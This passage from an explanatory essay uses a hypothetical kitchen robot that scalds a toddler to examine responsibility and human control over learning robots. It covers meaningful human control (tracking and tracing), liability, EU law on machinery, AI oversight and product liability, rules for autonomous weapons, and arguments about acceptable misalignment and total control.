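| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
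| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times less safe than if nobody had done anything. Policy G shares the benefit unequally but leaves nobody worse off, so Simpson and Müller find it acceptable when H isn't available. They would allow robot weapons on two conditions: enemy civilians must be safer than they would be facing an all-human army, and the risk to them must be as low as technology allows.

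A home robot should pass a similar test. If it prevents many burns to adults but scalds more toddlers than their parents would have, it resembles policy F. Its maker could truthfully advertise a fall in total injuries even though the risk to toddlers had risen.

### Volunteering, sharing and paying

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever a robot does. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about blaming an officer unfairly, since the person has volunteered. But signing a promise doesn't help anyone prevent an accident, and a company could pay an executive to sign it and change nothing else.

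Another answer is to divide responsibility among everyone involved. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) recommends making each share traceable throughout design and use, and warns of a "moral crumple zone", where the person nearest the machine takes the blame for failures of the wider system. In the kitchen, that could be the parent, or a remote worker who had three seconds to approve a plan. To avoid this, the parties need to agree on their duties beforehand, since otherwise each can blame the others after the accident. For example, the robot maker might be responsible for limits on carrying hot drinks, and the service company for reviewing any new habits.

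Strict liability determines who pays for an injury, but not who is to blame. Simpson and Müller give the example of a malaria drug that occasionally causes hallucinations. The company may be right to sell it, because it does more good than harm, and still owe compensation to the people it harms. Matthias thought that makers of learning machines couldn't justly be blamed or held liable, but his argument is less convincing for liability than for blame. A firm that profits from a robot can treat compensation for injuries as a cost of business, whether or not it could have foreseen each one. But paying compensation may not prevent the next accident, especially if it costs less than a redesign.

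### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out two conditions for it, tracking and tracing, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argue that having a person "in the loop" isn't enough, because that person may lack the information, options or training to make a difference.

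Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation. As a failure of tracking, they describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave correct answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow. To track the parent's reasons for keeping hot tea away from the child, the kitchen robot would have to meet both of these requirements:

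- If a child were within reach of the table's edge, the robot would take another route or wait.
- If no child were within reach, it could take the short route.

The robot in the example took the short route either way, so it failed the first requirement. Engineers could have discovered this by replaying the job with a child edited into the camera images. *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (2026) describes a similar review method, TRACE, in which the reviewer changes one fact and follows it through the system to find where it stops making a difference. Here, the reviewer might find that the planner never receives the child's position, so the robot still carries tea along the edge when a child is near. The maker would then have a specific fault to repair.

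People's reasons can also conflict. The parent wants the table cleared quickly and the child unharmed. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes a proposed rule for self-driving cars, under which the car follows a passenger's immediate wish only if it doesn't conflict with a more general aim such as safety. In one example, the car lets a passenger drive but takes over again when she fails to slow down for an obstruction. A robot with this rule would clear the table more slowly to keep the tea away from the child.

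Tracing requires at least one person who understands what the system can do and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. The same person has to meet both halves of the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In the kitchen, the same thing might have happened like this:

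| Party | Knew that the robot's habits could become dangerous | Accepted responsibility for its behaviour near children |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker's engineers | Yes, from their own tests | No, they left home safety to the robot maker |
| Robot maker's safety manager | No, the tests covered only the policy as shipped | Yes |
| Service company's staff | No, they reviewed only failed jobs | Only when a job failed |
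| Parent | No | Yes |

Nobody meets both halves of the tracing condition, so it fails even though everyone did what they had agreed to do. The robot maker could fix this by giving its safety manager the model maker's test results and the authority to switch off learning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that tracing is meant to ensure someone can prevent harm, as well as to identify who was responsible afterwards. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and treats the main problem as a "control gap", which designers close by making a system's risk morally acceptable rather than by finding someone to blame.

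Kozlovski objects that reasons often don't determine one best choice. Someone deciding between careers in law and music may find neither better, without finding them equally good. The robot might face a minor version of this when choosing between clearing the toy away now and letting the child play for ten more minutes. A system that responds to every relevant reason would still need some way to choose, and the person answering for it might be unable to explain its choice. But this is a smaller problem for safety, where choices such as whether to carry hot tea within a toddler's reach have a clear answer.

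Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge another limit of meaningful human control. It helps to show whose act something was, but it doesn't make the act right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both of its conditions.

### Whether the robot could be responsible

Hakli and Mäkelä argue in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016) that it would be a mistake to blame a robot itself, even if it had consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They focus on how the robot got its values. This avoids the usual dispute, in which sceptics name an ability that robots lack and engineers reply that they will build it into a later version.

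In a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth has thought carefully about her life and prefers a broader one, so their dean secretly has her brainwashed into sharing Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, when she thinks about it, approves of her new life. Mele holds that only Ann is autonomous, because Beth's values came from manipulation and she can't get rid of them.

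Hakli and Mäkelä argue that robots are in Beth's position. A robot that learns still needs a goal to start with, such as a score to maximise, and that goal guides everything it learns later. If the engineers chose the goal and the robot can't discard it, the robot isn't autonomous in the sense that moral responsibility requires.

The usual objection is that people don't choose their genes or upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of influence matters. They describe a man who becomes a mercenary because of his tyrannical father, then rejects those values and becomes a peace activist, and they doubt that a robot could do the same. Their argument therefore depends on robots being unable to revise their basic goals. Engineers might one day build a robot that could, but few parents would want it near their children, and its maker would have less control over it.

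None of this would help the scalded child. The robot has no money to pay for treatment, and punishing it would give its maker little reason to build a safer one.

### What European law requires

Three European Union laws deal with incomplete control more directly. Their requirements take effect on different dates:

| Law | Start date | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive (2024) | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers compensate people for harm from defective products, including software |
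| Machinery Regulation (2023) | 20 January 2027 | Machines that learn stay within a defined task and space, and people can correct them |
| AI Act (2024), Article 14 | August 2027 for AI in regulated products in the original text; the European Commission proposed August 2028 | People can oversee, override and stop high-risk systems |

The Machinery Regulation has rules for "self-evolving behaviour", which includes behaviour that changes through machine learning. The control system must not let the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Software that performs a safety function must allow its safety-related decisions to be recorded. This data must be kept for a year, and records of which versions of the safety software were installed must be kept for five years.

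These rules might not have protected the child, because carrying a mug along a table is within both the robot's task and its movement space. The maker would also have to meet the regulation's general safety requirements. The records are for showing authorities that a machine complies with the law, so they may explain less about an accident than the event recorders Winfield's group designed. The regulation excludes some household appliances that other EU product laws cover, so a lawyer would first have to establish whether it applies to the kitchen robot.

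Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, which can include a robot's AI if it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an independent safety assessment. The maker must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it in a safe state. This resembles the first half of tracing. A company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, so the service company may need a trained supervisor. The Act doesn't place this duty on someone using a robot privately at home, such as the parent.

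The Product Liability Directive matters most after an injury. The claimant has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Under the 1985 directive that it replaces, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. That defence suited products that stay the same after sale better than robots that receive updates.

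The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from software, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, while the product is within the "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has this control if it makes or authorises changes to the product, or if it can supply updates. Cruise, for example, could correct the software in its cars after the San Francisco accident. If the robot maker could do the same but left the mug route uncorrected, it might have to pay the family. The model maker might also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component.

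The directive treats the ability to change the robot as a form of control. Liability doesn't depend on whether the manufacturer could have predicted the particular accident, which was the main question for Matthias. This closes much of the responsibility gap for compensation. Part of the gap remains because a manufacturer can usually escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge during its period of control didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. National governments can restrict this defence.

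The family may also struggle to prove that a neural network was defective. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume a defect, although the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. A family that bought its robot in November 2026 would have to rely on the older rules, because the new ones cover only robots sold later.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

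The AI Act doesn't apply to military systems. The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Many autonomous weapons need a senior review before development and another before the armed forces use them.

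The word "appropriate" lets the department require different levels of judgement for a missile defence system and a drone that searches for targets. It also gives outsiders little to check, whereas Article 14 lists what a supervisor must be able to do. By Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's standard, a decision made well before an attack could still count as meaningful control, but only if the commander understood how the weapon would behave. They doubt that commanders can always understand this. A commander would have to assess the weapon's range and accuracy, the civilians nearby, the risk of hacking, the operators' training and whether anyone could switch the weapon off in time.

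Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in 2026. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called for a binding treaty by 2026. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on these weapons and three voted against. But the Geneva group works by consensus, so a few countries can block a text that most others support.

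### Acceptable misalignment

Laws that refer to residual risk assume that some risk will remain after every precaution. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that robots that keep learning new skills cannot be fully aligned with human values. They argue that no authority can speak for everyone affected, and that a list of values is too vague if it is short and contains conflicts if it is long. They add that values change over time, and that engineers may be unable to teach a robot all the exceptions that people take for granted.

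They compare a robot with a playground. Children will sometimes fall, so designers limit the height of the equipment and put soft ground beneath it. In their view, the remaining risk of a robot acting against people's values is acceptable only if it meets three conditions:

- **Limited:** Its makers have reduced the risk as far as reasonably possible, taking into account how likely and severe the harm is, how vulnerable the people exposed are, and whether the harm can be undone.
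- **Justified:** Someone can publicly defend imposing the risk, including on the people who bear it.
- **Modifiable:** People can revise the assessment. As the climate warms, for example, playground equipment that used to be safe can burn children.

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, but van Lier and colleagues point out that it doesn't fully explain how. They propose introducing robots in stages. Developers first make a robot's abilities and limits clear, and experts decide where it is suitable. An organisation such as a hospital or museum then tries it under supervision and establishes what it may learn. Families could have one at home only after this trial, under rules like those for pets, with licences for some robots and a team that can remove dangerous ones.

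This could have revealed the mug habit before the robot entered a home. But a museum has few hot drinks at toddler height, so the trial would have to be more like the kitchen. The proposal also relies on limits to what the robot may learn at home, and the paper doesn't explain how engineers would enforce them.

The argument that full alignment is impossible is weaker for injuries than for contested values. People disagree about how tidy a home should be, but almost everyone agrees that a robot shouldn't scald children, so a maker can't use moral disagreement to excuse that failure. Van Lier and colleagues doubt that anyone has the authority to choose values for everyone, yet they let a group of experts decide which risks are acceptable. Letting people revise the decision reduces this problem, but the people most at risk still don't get a vote. Van Lier and colleagues acknowledge that they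 haven't settled who would oversee the stages or what laws would enforce them.

### Whether total control is desirable

Van Lier and colleagues doubt that full alignment is possible. In *A new control problem?*, Nyholm (2022) questions whether people should want complete control over every robot. He counts control as complete only if someone can understand, monitor, direct and stop the robot in every circumstance.

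Nyholm argues that people value some kinds of control for their own sake, such as self-control, but consider it wrong for one person to control another completely. A robot with a human face and behaviour can represent a person even if it has no mind. Wanting total control over such a robot may therefore symbolise something wrong, just as violence against it might appear to glorify violence against people. Nyholm recommends avoiding humanlike robots unless there is a strong reason to build them, such as therapy for autistic children. He prefers machines that people can regard as extensions of themselves, because controlling those would be a form of self-control.

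Nyholm doubts that robots will have humanlike minds, so he objects to what the control expresses rather than to any harm it does to the robot. But puppeteers have complete control over humanlike figures, and few people find that disturbing. It would be more worrying if giving orders to humanlike robots made people more domineering towards each other, but he offers no evidence that it does.

Treating a robot as an extension of its user could also put blame on the wrong person. If the kitchen robot's actions counted as the parent's own, the scald might look like a failure of the parent's self-control, even though the parent knew nothing about the new route. Nyholm allows that an organisation can also extend its agency through a machine, in which case the criticism could fall on the robot maker or the service company instead.

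He also accepts that a humanlike robot outside people's control might be unsafe. A parent with a toddler has good reason to worry more about that danger than about the symbolism. His practical advice is easier to follow, because a robot with wheels, two arms and no face can clear a table well.
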